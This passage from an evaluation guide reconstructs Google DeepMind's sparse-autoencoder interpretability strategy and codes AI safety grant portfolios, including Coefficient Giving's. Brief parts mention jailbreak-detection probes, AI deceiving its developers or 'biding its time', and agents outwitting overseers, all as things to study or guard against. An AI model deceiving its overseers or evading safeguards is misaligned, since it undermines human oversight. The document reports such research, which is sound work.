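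An evaluator could also use the entries to prepare interviews, for example by giving people who work on steering the list of assumptions and asking them to cross out any they don't believe. Someone who crosses out "no mesaoptimisers" must have another reason for thinking that steering will help, and the evaluator can ask what it is.

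## A safety team: a worked reconstruction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on one technique, stopped treating it as a priority in March 2025, and later publicly explained what it had been trying to do. An evaluator can reconstruct the team's theory of impact from what it wrote at the time, then compare that theory with what the team did and what it now remembers. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives only the theory behind the newer approach.

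Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. The model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that learns to rebuild those activations from a small number of components. Researchers hope each component will stand for a recognisable concept, such as "this phrase is an idiom".

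Outsiders can read the team's papers and blog posts and see which projects it published, but they can't run a participant check, ask about particular decisions, or read the planning notes for rejected projects. A reconstruction from public sources is therefore a draft for the team's members to correct.

### What the team wrote before the change

The evaluator should start with texts from before March 2025, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcome. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) that the field's core goal is to be able to look at a finished network and understand what it does and why. He was giving his own view of a whole field, and understanding a network doesn't by itself make anyone safer.

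The Google DeepMind team's own goals were more specific. In an April 2024 progress update, the team listed two, to "scale sparse autoencoders to larger models" and to do more basic science on them. Both are activities, and neither specifies what should improve as a result.

Other texts from 2024 give some of the reasons. In a footnote to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues write that if an SAE can break activations into components that are faithful, few and interpretable, they expect the result to be "a useful basis in its own right" for understanding and altering models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, which announced a free collection of SAEs, describes the hope that an SAE will do its job best by finding the concepts that the model actually uses.

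Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper on the same collection, that "if this approach succeeds it could help unlock" uses such as correcting a model's false statements, explaining unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by AI agents. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) list interpretability among the wider safety group's three "big bets" and call it a "potential enabler" of the group's other work, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities and training them to behave well.

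An evaluator could turn these fragments into five propositions:

1. If an SAE learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few components, the components will match concepts that the model uses.
2. If researchers have such components, they will find it easier to explain and change what models do.
3. If anyone can download good SAEs, more researchers will attempt this kind of work.
4. If researchers can explain and change models, they can build tools against false statements and deception.
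5. If these tools exist, developers will use them, and AI will do less harm.

The chart shows how the propositions fit together and where each link came from.

```
SAEs rebuild activations from a few components
      |
      |  stated, as a hope
      v
The components match the model's concepts
      |
      |  stated
      v
Researchers can explain and    <-- stated --   Free SAEs for
change models more easily                      outside researchers
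      |
      |  stated, as a possibility
      v
Tools against false statements and deception
      |
      |  inferred
      v
Developers use the tools
      |
      |  inferred
      v
AI does less harm
```

The team's texts from 2024 contain a good deal about the top of this chart and very little about the bottom. "Potential enabler" implies that somebody will use the tools, but not who will use them or what they will do differently. The invented safety team's sentence about audits had the same gap. Shah and colleagues seem to have known about the wider problem, since they acknowledged that their bets did "not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk".

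### The warrant behind the scores

The step from rebuilding activations to finding concepts needs a warrant, because an SAE could manage the first without the second. The SAEs in Gemma Scope learned by minimising this quantity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

Here x is the model's activations and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, so the first term measures error. The second term counts the active components, and λ sets the penalty for each one. An SAE therefore scores well if it is accurate and uses few components. Nothing in the formula refers to the model's own concepts, which nobody knows in advance.

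A strong warrant would be that the model's own concepts give the most compact breakdown of its activations, so the best-scoring SAE is the one that finds them. A weak warrant would be that some of the SAE's components will be close enough to those concepts to be useful. The team's texts fit the weak warrant better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected an interpretable set of components to be useful even if it missed part of what the model was doing. The Gemma Scope paper lists as an open problem whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts at all.

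However, the weak warrant doesn't explain how the team measured progress. The Gated SAE paper's main result is that a new design needed half as many active components to reach similar accuracy. That brings the team closer to its goals only if better scores tend to come with more useful components. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned that the scores were an incomplete measure, and they also asked people to judge how interpretable the components were without knowing which design they came from. The new design did about as well as the old one. The evaluator should record "better scores mean more useful SAEs" as an inferred warrant, since the team acted on it while expressing some doubt.

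Later research makes this warrant look implausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Real models may differ from artificial data. The result is evidence against the belief, but not against the claim that the safety team held it in 2024, because the team could not have known the result then.

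### What the team chose to work on

The team's choices in 2024 fit the top half of the chart. It published two new SAE designs and then built Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million components. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, building it took about 15 percent as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study. The stored activations took up as much space as a million copies of English Wikipedia. The team acted as if a shortage of good SAEs was holding the field back.

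At least two other explanations fit the same choices. The team may have planned to build the SAEs, which outsiders couldn't afford to do, and leave practical uses to them. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the cost of training SAEs kept researchers outside industry from using them widely, and in their list of open problems they invite others to try SAEs on real-world tasks against "fair baselines". The team may also have been following Anthropic, a rival AI company that had done much to make SAEs popular. The April 2024 update describes attempts to reproduce several of Anthropic's ideas.

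The team's reaction to bad news is more informative than its reaction to good news. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, SAEs should already enable the team to do "something new today". The task was to detect users asking for help with something harmful, including users who hid the request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

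The team compared two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A linear probe uses all the activations, while an SAE probe uses only a few of the SAE's components. The team expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would have fewer chances to fit accidental patterns. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, some with new kinds of jailbreak. Some harmless prompts looked alarming, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters.

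The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE component couldn't fit the examples it learned from. A probe with about 20 components could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs helped the team notice accidental differences in formatting between its harmful and harmless examples. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes.

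Smith and colleagues said that this result would not have changed their direction on its own, but other researchers had reported similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks that seemed to suit SAEs, such as detecting poor-quality data. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote that paper, so it isn't entirely independent.

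The team then made SAE research a lower priority. Changing course in response to evidence suggests that the team had been acting on a belief, since habit would have kept it going. The evaluator can also infer that the belief that mattered was that SAEs were useful, because the experiment tested this and provided little evidence about whether their scores could still improve. The change may have started earlier, though. Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the team's posts, places a hiring notice for applied interpretability before the March report. If the list is in order of publication, the team was already recruiting for practical work when it announced the results.

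### The team's later account

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives the team's own explanation. The researchers took up SAEs because they thought SAEs might make any activation interpretable, which would make much of their other work easier. This closely matches the second proposition. They also say that their guiding aim had been ambitious reverse-engineering, which they hoped would eventually help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) go well, but that their main focus in practice was "general deep understanding". In Argyris and Schön's terms, the team is describing a gap between its espoused theory and its theory-in-use.

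The later account also supports the inferred warrant about scores. The team regrets judging SAEs by accuracy and sparsity, because it didn't know how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. Nanda (2025) was blunter about the first half of 2024 in a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, where he said, "I honestly don't think I learned that much."

People who admit mistakes are usually more believable. But the team was also trying to persuade other researchers to follow its new approach, and a clear story about an old method that failed and a new one that works is more persuasive. In hindsight, the team could have made the account tidier than the events were without intending to mislead anyone.

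There are signs that this happened. Google DeepMind's April 2024 update describes experiments in which the team used SAEs to steer a model's behaviour, with better results than the usual method in some cases and worse in others. So the team was already trying SAEs on at least one practical task when, according to the later account, it was mostly chasing scores. In a 2025 footnote, the team says it "would certainly have predicted" in 2024 that SAEs would make steering easier. It may have expected that, but the mixed results from April make "certainly" sound too strong.

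The team had also doubted full reverse-engineering earlier than the later account suggests. In 2023 it tried to work out exactly how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, a project that Shah and colleagues say fell short of its ambitious goal. In its write-up, the team took this failure as evidence against ever reverse-engineering everything in a model. It added that interpretability should help with practical tasks and could do so without a complete explanation. Much of the "pragmatic" view of 2025 was therefore already present in 2023, although the team hadn't yet organised its work around it.

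The newer approach has a much clearer theory than the old one. The researchers now start from a way to reduce risk, choose an intermediate goal, and measure their progress on a task that tracks it. They also list which of their beliefs are "load-bearing", such as the belief that the work should pay off within about ten years. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team has since worked on probes and helped put safeguards against misuse into Google's products. This supplies the step missing in 2024, a developer who uses the tool. An evaluator who read the later texts first could easily add that step to the earlier theory by mistake.

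The table marks each belief as stated, inferred or contradicted. "Contradicted" means the sources conflict on whether the team held the belief, not that the belief is false.

| Belief | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs will find the concepts a model uses | Stated, as a hope | The 2024 announcement; Lieberum and colleagues treat it as an open question |
| Better scores mean more useful SAEs | Inferred | The team's work in 2024; its later regret about using these scores |
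| Interpretable components make models easier to explain and change | Stated | Rajamanoharan and colleagues; the later account agrees |
| Free SAEs will lead to more ambitious outside research | Stated | The 2024 announcement and the release itself |
| SAEs could lead to tools against deception | Stated, as a possibility | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Developers will use the tools, and AI will do less harm | Inferred | "Potential enabler" is the nearest statement |
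| The work should aim at near-complete reverse-engineering | Contradicted | The 2025 account says this was the aim; the team had doubted it in 2023 |

### When sources conflict

The evaluator should keep rival versions of a theory side by side and record when each was written and which period it describes. The evaluator should give more weight to what the team did when explaining what guided a decision, and to documents from the time when establishing what the team promised.

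In 2023 the team wrote that partial understanding could be enough, but in 2025 it recalled having aimed at ambitious reverse-engineering. Most of its projects from early 2024 were attempts to improve SAEs in general, and a few were practical experiments. This fits the recollection better than the 2023 statement, so the recollection is probably the better guide to how the team chose its projects. The report should still include the 2023 statement, because it shows that the team had a reason to change course well before it did.

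A funder might instead ask whether the team had promised a way to detect deceptive AI. Documents are enough to show that it had not. The Gemma Scope paper said only that SAEs "could help", and called them an immature technique.

Dates matter because people repeat and revise their reasons. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda argues that without a way to measure what a model is thinking, developers couldn't distinguish an AI that shares their aims from one that is "just biding its time". That would explain why deep understanding matters for safety, but the evaluator would have to find out when he gave the talk before using it as evidence of what guided the team in 2024. When the podcaster Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda in September 2025, he described the most ambitious vision for the field as one that Nanda "once dreamed of". This description supports the recollection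 of an ambitious past, but it is also retrospective and in Wiblin's words, not Nanda's.

Company statements can change more slowly than a team's plans. In early April 2025, shortly after the report on SAEs, Google DeepMind (2025) described its "extensive research in interpretability" as a way to make AI decisions more transparent. This doesn't conflict with the team's report, because SAEs are only one interpretability method. But someone who relied on the company's statement would not have learned that the team had changed direction.

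Giving conduct more weight than words can also mislead. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a new collection of interpretability tools, including SAEs, less than three weeks after the team presented its pragmatic approach. From the release alone, an evaluator might conclude that the team hadn't changed. But Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's effort had moved elsewhere and that the release was meant to help outside researchers. Smith and colleagues had also said in March that SAEs would remain in the team's toolkit. To judge whether the team's conduct matched its words, the evaluator would need to know how much staff time the release took and when the work began.

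### Questions for the team

Interviews could fill most of the remaining gaps. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that they disagree about how much curiosity-driven science to do, so the evaluator should talk to each person alone, and before showing anyone the chart. Most of these questions ask about particular decisions:

- **When you chose SAEs, what else could you have worked on, and what ended the discussion?** The answer may show whether the team made its own bet or followed Anthropic.
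- **Who did you expect to use Gemma Scope, and for what?** If the team had particular users and tasks in mind, it probably did plan a division of labour.
- **Suppose the SAE probes had won. Who at Google would have used them, and what would that person have done differently?** This asks for the missing steps between a working tool and less harm.
- **What result did you expect from the test on harmful requests, and did anyone write it down?** A dated prediction is better evidence than a memory of one.
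- **Who doubted in 2024 that near-complete reverse-engineering was possible, and what did that person work on?** The contradiction may turn out to be a disagreement between colleagues.
- **What result in the middle of 2024 would have made you stop?** If nobody can name one, the team may not have been testing a belief about usefulness until later.

The evaluator should also ask for documents that staff wrote before they knew the outcome, such as project proposals and requests for computing power. Staff who requested 15 percent of the computing power needed to train a model probably had to give a reason. They would have written it for a manager, so they might have exaggerated the benefits, but the results couldn't have influenced what they wrote.

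The participant check could include a deliberately false proposition, such as that the team expected SAEs to replace all other safety tests.

### Two theories written late

DeepMind's team explained its old theory after abandoning it. Other organisations write their theories down while still following them, sometimes because an outsider asks.

AI Safety Camp brings newcomers together to work part-time on safety projects for about three months. An organiser wrote *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* when the camp was on its tenth edition, after someone pointed out in a private discussion about its fundraiser that the camp's theory was unclear. The organiser gives a personal view and warns that colleagues might disagree about what is central.

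The organiser lists learning by doing, meeting collaborators, the projects' direct results, and finding out whether one is suited to the work, in order of importance. The last is there mainly because other people often mention it. The post includes a flowchart with the explanation "I was told to include one of these". The organiser doesn't find such charts useful for thinking, so an evaluator who collected only the flowchart would have the version drawn for other people.

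The text around the flowchart is more useful, because it connects the theory to decisions. The organiser expects the projects' results to matter less than what people learn. Even so, every project must aim for a real effect on AI safety, partly because people learn to do useful work by attempting it. Without that explanation, the rule would suggest that the camp exists to produce research. The camp also rarely relies on experienced mentors, which makes sense if newcomers can learn a good deal from one another.

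The evidence on meeting collaborators is weaker. When the camp moved online, members of different teams had less contact, and attempts to make up for this had limited success because people were busy. The organiser concedes that nobody would design an event this way if networking were its main purpose. The move therefore suggests that low costs and large numbers mattered more than networking, at least at that point. The organiser names practical constraints and scale as influences on the design, but they aren't on the ranked list.

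METR, a nonprofit that assesses how dangerous AI models are, has an even more informal account. A 2026 forum comment describes its aim as preventing an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. METR would keep working out how dangerous current and near-future systems are and explain its findings without campaigning. The comment suggests several ways this could help. Politicians might one day be more willing to act and need good information, METR might find problems that companies had missed, and the public might be more likely to hear about early warning signs.

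The comment's author writes like someone who has long helped to shape METR's message, but an evaluator would have to confirm this before treating the comment as the organisation's theory. The author believes the broad theory has stayed the same throughout METR's existence, but adds that this memory may be wrong. The author also says they may have put more emphasis in the past on conditional commitments, which are companies' promises to take certain precautions if their models become dangerous enough. The evaluator can check this against METR's older publications.

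The camp's theory is easier to check against what the camp has done, because the organiser ties it to past choices. Most of the METR comment concerns events that may never happen. But the preference it expresses for explaining over campaigning implies a warrant, presumably that people in power trust a neutral expert more than an advocate. The evaluator could look for a case in which METR agreed with a proposed law and had to decide whether to support it publicly.

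### Candour and access inside companies

Staff on a company's safety team may also know the answer to an evaluator's question but not be free to give it. Shah and Farquhar say that most of Google DeepMind's work on developing safeguards is unpublished, as is most of its recent experimental work on having AI systems debate each other. An outsider who infers a theory from publications will therefore give too much weight to the kind of work a company is willing to release. For the interpretability team, that could make free tools for academics look more central than safeguards for Google's own products.

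The team has addressed the suspicion that commercial pressure caused its change of direction. In Google DeepMind's list of common objections, the researchers deny that they needed to prove themselves useful to Google and say they have "a lot of autonomy". They add that people outside AI companies had argued for a similar approach. This outside support makes the approach more plausible but doesn't establish why the team adopted it. The denial may well be true, but researchers under pressure would have reason to say the same. Records of which projects managers turned down would be better evidence.

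Staff may also be unsure what they are allowed to tell outsiders. Suppose an AI company dismisses a safety researcher after the researcher talks to an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher revealed confidential information, and the researcher says talking to evaluators was part of the job.

If the company is right, its staff may still be free to discuss their views with outsiders as long as they protect confidential information. If the researcher is right, even contact that is part of someone's job can be risky. Colleagues who can't tell which account is correct may say less to the next evaluator, whatever the company's policy.

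The evaluator should therefore agree on rules with the company before interviewing anyone. A written agreement could list the subjects staff may discuss, bar managers from seeing individual answers, and let people check their quotations before publication. It should also protect staff who criticise the company's strategy. If the company refuses these terms, the evaluator can report the refusal.

Researchers can answer many useful questions without disclosing secrets. For example, they can explain why they expect a tool to reduce harm without revealing how well it works on an unreleased model. Former employees may be able to speak more freely, but some will still be bound by confidentiality, and some may have left because they disagreed with the team's direction.

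When someone doesn't answer, the evaluator should record whether the person didn't know, preferred not to say, or wasn't allowed to. If all three are left blank on the chart, readers will assume the team never had a theory about that link.

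## A grant portfolio: recovering the theory behind the money

A foundation that pays for 200 projects may have a good reason for each one without ever having combined those reasons into a single theory. To recover its theory of impact, an evaluator has to work out what each grant was supposed to achieve and whether the grants belong to a common plan. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) gave its evaluators a similar task in 2013, when they assessed several years of its work on climate change.

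### A theory for 57 projects

UNEP's climate work consisted of 57 projects, some of which contained several smaller ones. A division in Paris was responsible for the work on cutting emissions, while one in Nairobi managed most of the projects on forests and on adapting to a warmer climate. The official plan listed the results each part of the work should achieve, but the evaluators found serious faults in it. Some of the causes it listed had no connection to their supposed effects, and the agency changed the indicators and targets every two years.

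The evaluators read UNEP's strategy papers and interviewed staff. From these they reconstructed a theory for each part of the work, then combined the parts into a theory for the whole. As a participant check, they sent drafts of the separate theories to the programme's coordinator and the heads of the units involved for comment.

UNEP's *Theory of change*, a guide to the agency's evaluation methods, distinguishes an output, such as a new service, from an outcome, which is the use somebody makes of that output. Intermediate states, such as a country's shift to renewable energy, come between the outcome and the final impact. Each step may depend on outside conditions. UNEP calls a condition a driver if the project has some control over it, and an assumption if it has none.

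Suppose UNEP gives a government a study of wind power. The study is an output, and the government's use of it in an energy plan is an outcome. Whether anyone then builds wind farms may depend on support from other donors, which UNEP can try to arrange, and on interest rates, which it can't affect.

The evaluators used the reconstructed theory to group results from different parts of the programme that were supposed to cause the same change, and to find links and conditions missing from the official plan. They judged whether the work was likely to have an impact by checking whether the expected outcomes had happened, whether the later links made sense, whether the outside conditions held, and whether there were early signs of wider change. They could then assess whether UNEP was likely to be contributing to a larger change, but not how much of that change was due to UNEP.

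The evidence was limited. The evaluators reviewed 19 projects and visited six countries, and only three of UNEP's partners answered their survey. They also corrected the theory while reconstructing it, moving results to what they considered the proper level. This made the theory more useful for assessing the programme but a less certain record of what the staff had believed.

The process was also slow. When staff received the draft of the main report in February 2014, much of its information was more than a year old, and they seemed less interested in it than in the earlier drafts. Even so, the agency routinely reconstructs program theories, and its evaluation office has used theories of change in project evaluations since 2009.

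### Whose theory is it?

UNEP's projects at least shared an official objective. A foundation mostly chooses among plans other people have written, so each grant has at least two theories behind it, the grantee's and the grantmaker's.

Suppose a foundation pays for a summer course in AI safety. The teachers expect students to change careers because they discover that they are good at the work. The foundation's grantmaker, who recommended the grant, expects most of the students to have chosen this career already, and values the course because it helps research groups spot the best ones. Both theories predict that graduates will go into AI safety. But only the teachers would have reason to worry if every student arrived already committed, because the course might then be changing no one's career.

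There may be no third theory for the portfolio as a whole. The foundation's director might approve the course because it is cheap and a research laboratory because a colleague trusts its founder. An evaluator can still draw a diagram in which the course supplies the laboratory with staff, but this is only a hypothesis about what the foundation was thinking. Better evidence would be a decision that makes sense only in light of other grants, such as turning down a second good course because graduates of the first can't find jobs.

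### Coding the grants

To compare many grants, the evaluator can ask the same questions about each one:

- What will the grantee do?
- Whose behaviour should change as a result?
- Why would it change?
- What should be better in the end?
- Which other grants have to succeed for this one to matter?

The third question is about the mechanism, and the answer will often be missing. The evaluator should mark each answer as stated or inferred, note whether it came from the grantee or the grantmaker, and leave a blank where there is no evidence.

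Many classifications cover only the first question. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects from four AI safety training schemes and labelled them by research theme, treating each project as a bet. Themes show what a field works on, but they don't identify the theory behind a project. The interviews with AI safety experts showed that people can favour interpretability for very different reasons.

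The table codes six grants by an invented foundation. The first column gives the activity.

| Grant | Amount | Whose behaviour should change | Mechanism | End state | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that builds auditing tools | $6,000,000 | AI developers | Specific evidence of danger makes them delay a release | Fewer dangerous models | Audit law |
| Institute that drafts an audit law | $3,000,000 | Legislators | A finished draft makes it easier to act | Compulsory audits | Auditing tools |
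| Summer course | $400,000 | Students | They discover that they are good at the work | More safety researchers | Student groups, for applicants |
| Shared office | $300,000 | Safety researchers | Chance conversations lead to joint projects | Better research | None |
| Fellowships for journalists | $200,000 | Voters | Better reporting makes them worry about unsafe AI | Public support for regulation | Audit law, for something to support |
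| University student groups | $100,000 | Students | Friends make the career seem normal | More safety researchers | Summer course, for training |

The laboratory gets 60 percent of the $10 million and the institute 30 percent, so the foundation's main aim seems to be to have AI models audited. Half of the grants are for people who do safety research or might take it up, which suggests that the foundation is also building a profession, but these three grants receive only 8 percent of the money.

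Neither count measures how strongly the foundation believes in a theory. A laboratory costs more than a student group because it needs engineers and computing power, while the group needs only a room and some food. Staff time can rank the grants differently. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that helping to create a new grantee initially takes far more labour per dollar than funding an existing one. If the invented foundation had to find somebody to start the summer course, its staff may have spent months on the course and a few days on the laboratory.

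The last column of the table shows that the two grants may depend on each other. Developers may ignore the auditing tools unless a law requires audits, and the law will achieve little if nobody has tools that work. Suppose each grant has a 50 percent chance of success, independently of the other. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent, but the chance that both do is only 25 percent. If each is useless without the other, the foundation's $9 million has only a 25 percent chance of achieving anything.

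The foundation may not know this. One grantmaker could have recommended the laboratory and another the institute without ever discussing their plans, each assuming that someone else would handle the rest.

### What the amounts leave out

Even a foundation that compares all its grants carefully may spend little on what it considers its best opportunity. Berger says that Coefficient Giving has historically tried to spend so that an additional dollar would do about as much good in one area as in another. For two areas, this means choosing amounts *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that

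*B*₁′(*x*₁) = *B*₂′(*x*₂)

where *B*₁′ and *B*₂′ stand for the good that the next dollar would do in each area. An evaluator sees the amounts but not the benefits. The first $100,000 for student groups might do more good than anything else in the portfolio, but once every interested university has a group, more money would do very little. The small total would then show that the foundation had run out of groups to fund, even though it thought highly of them.

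The mix of grants also depends on who applied. Suppose the invented foundation received 80 applications, 60 of them for building the profession through courses, offices and student groups. It accepted three of these 60, or 5 percent, and three of the other 20, or 15 percent. Half its grants went to building the profession, but it was three times as likely to accept an application for something else. The higher rate could reflect its theory, or the other applications may have been better.

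A gap in a portfolio can be just as ambiguous. The foundation may leave a subject alone because another funder already pays for it, or because nobody on its staff understands it. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, explained such a gap when it launched a fund for work on transformative AI. For now, the fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI, because its managers see fewer opportunities in other work on those risks and have limited expertise. An outsider who saw only the grants might have concluded that the managers didn't consider those risks important.

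Failures are hard to interpret when a funder backs projects that are unlikely to succeed. Berger told Smith (2026), in the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organisation took up AI safety because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". If a foundation makes ten independent grants, each with a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten will fail, so ten failures would be only weak evidence that its theory was wrong. But a foundation could excuse any run of failures this way, so the evaluator should check whether anyone estimated the chances beforehand.

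### Records to ask for

The evaluator needs more than the list of grants, because an evaluator cannot separate what people believe from what they value by looking only at their choices. Rejected applications help most when they resemble successful ones. If the foundation funded one summer course and turned down another of similar size and quality, the difference between them may show what the grantmaker thought a course was for.

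Renewal decisions show how the foundation responded to evidence. If it renews the summer course even though hardly any graduates have gone into AI safety, it may value something other than careers, or it may think it is too early to judge the results. If it drops a course whose graduates did well, the evaluator should find out whether another funder took over.

Internal write-ups are often the best source, and they have the same strengths and weaknesses as a research team's project proposals. A good write-up includes doubts and predictions as well as reasons for making the grant. The evaluator can compare it with private interviews and ask each grantmaker to place the main assumptions on an importance-certainty chart.

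### Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025 and, according to Smith, was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Its technical AI safety team increased its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

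The public grant lists are probably incomplete. They showed 226 AI grants for 2025, including those for policy and training, which leaves surprisingly few for anything besides technical research. Some entries combine several grants, and the organisation may not publish others. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, could save an evaluator some work, but it also relies on public sources.

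The table codes five descriptions of AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy published under its old name, along with one about farm animals. The sample is too small to represent the portfolio, but it shows what a typical description contains.

| Grantee | Amount | Activity | Whose behaviour should change | Mechanism | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $1,557,000 | Research on how training shapes what models do in new situations | Not stated | Better understanding could lead to useful applications | Progress in AI alignment |
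| MATS Research | $660,000 | Research projects by people in a training programme | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trajectory Labs | $250,087 | Office space and events in Toronto | People working on AI safety there, by implication | Not stated | A stronger local community |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $42,807 | A cybersecurity bootcamp | Students interested in AI safety | Training builds expertise | More expertise in cybersecurity |
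| Winners of a hackathon | $20,000 | Prizes in an AI safety category | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Produtor do Bem | $600,000 | Certifying farms' treatment of animals | Companies that buy from farms | A credible certifier helps ensure that they keep their promises | Better conditions for farm animals |

The entry for Produtor do Bem, a Brazilian certifier, has the clearest theory. Many Brazilian companies had promised to follow animal welfare standards, but few organisations existed to certify the farms. An evaluator could test this theory by checking whether companies keep their promises more often when a certifier is available.

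The AI safety entries explain much less. The entry for Timaeus says that its research could be useful for alignment, but not who would use it. None of the five entries mentions another grant that would have to succeed for its own grant to work. For example, the office in Toronto might be useful only if other funders pay the people who work there, but the description doesn't say whether this is so. These are short public notices, so the omissions don't show that the grantmakers lacked a theory.

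In this sample, the share of money counted as research also depends heavily on how the evaluator labels one grant. The five entries cover 11 grants worth about $2.5 million. Timaeus received two of the grants and 62 percent of the money. The other nine mostly paid for training, workspace or prizes. But the grant to MATS Research paid for research projects, and if the evaluator counts it as research, the research share rises from 62 to 88 percent. A single large grant could also change the shares. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, which is about 14 times as much as all five entries combined.

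### The reasoning it has published

Coefficient Giving has published much of the reasoning behind its theory of impact outside the grant descriptions. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications in 21 areas of technical AI safety research in its *Request for Proposals*, and gave two reasons for wanting the work. The first was that AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers. The second was that many techniques that keep such agents safe might fail on superintelligent systems, which could outwit their overseers, so the field also needed more fundamental research. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and suggested around a hundred projects in a separate guide to the research areas.

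The request also ranks the areas. Stars mark eight favourites, and half of these are about stress-testing AI systems, for example by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Three areas, including "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", have a mark that means applicants face a high bar.

Discouraging people from looking for new techniques seems to conflict with the second reason for the programme, that today's techniques are likely to fail on superintelligent systems. The funder may have thought that most moonshots would fail, or that its staff couldn't tell the good ones from the bad. It acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew. It also encouraged other work that might scale, such as methods for estimating how often a model will do something very rare but very harmful. The rejected applications would help to explain the funder's choice, especially if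 reviewers recorded whether they doubted the idea or their own ability to judge it.

The request explains why each kind of research would help people understand or control AI, but barely explains why developers would adopt the results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team left out the same step in 2024. The funder may have expected researchers at AI companies to adopt any technique that worked. If so, the evaluator could ask which earlier grants had produced techniques that those researchers adopted.

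Only one of the five AI safety descriptions clearly fits any of the 21 areas. Timaeus's research belongs under the theoretical study of why models generalise well or badly, which is not starred. A call for research proposals doesn't cover courses and offices, and some of the grants may be older than the call, so the mismatch isn't evidence of hypocrisy.

Berger's letter better explains the other grants. He recalls that when the organisation began funding AI safety, the field lacked talent and a clear strategy, so it mainly paid for training programmes and early research centres and left them free to explore. By early 2025, the technical team believed that the field no longer lacked useful research directions and was mainly short of money and people. On this account, a bootcamp in Massachusetts and a large research grant address different shortages in the same field.

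Part of that account is hindsight, and Berger chose successful examples. He says the training programme now called MATS started as a side project by students connected with Stanford. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It has since grown to around 100 scholars per cohort and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The evaluator should look for what the grantmaker wrote in 2019, and for similar projects from those years that failed.

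The 80 percent figure doesn't show how MATS works, either. The programme accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, many of whom might have entered the field anyway. It could be teaching people to do safety research, as the teachers of the invented summer course believed, or helping employers find people who were already able and willing. Comparing the applicants it accepted with those it narrowly rejected would help distinguish these explanations.

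### Without a single theory

Berger writes that Coefficient Giving doesn't have "a single theory of change" for making AI go well. It spreads its bets and looks for work that would help in many possible futures. He warns against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees almost like subcontractors in the funder's own plan. He argues that a funder can support an opportunity that is cost-effective enough without agreeing with the grantee about strategy.

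An evaluator should take this seriously before drawing a diagram that joins more than 200 grants. But a funder can't judge whether a grant is cost-effective without some belief about what it will cause. For a course, somebody has to estimate how many students will become researchers because of it, and how much their work will help. These beliefs may differ from grant to grant, and the evaluator should look for them in the write-ups and calculations. Staff have begun to share AI tools for producing both, so the evaluator should also ask which reasons came from the grantmaker and which from the software.

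The evaluator can also check whether the organisation diversifies in practice. Berger says its leaders are paying more attention to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon, and have put a colleague, Claire Zabel, in charge of preparing for it. But if he had to choose, he would rather build up organisations that can grow in 2027 and 2028 than raise spending on AI in 2026. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is now looking for founders to take on AI safety problems that "no one owns".

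New organisations need time to hire people and produce results. A funder certain that only a year remained would probably fund existing teams instead. Zabel's work and Project Tailwind therefore suit different futures, as one would expect from a funder that is hedging. An evaluator would need to know how money and staff time were divided between the two projects to find out how much weight the funder gives each future.

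### Sorting organisations for donors

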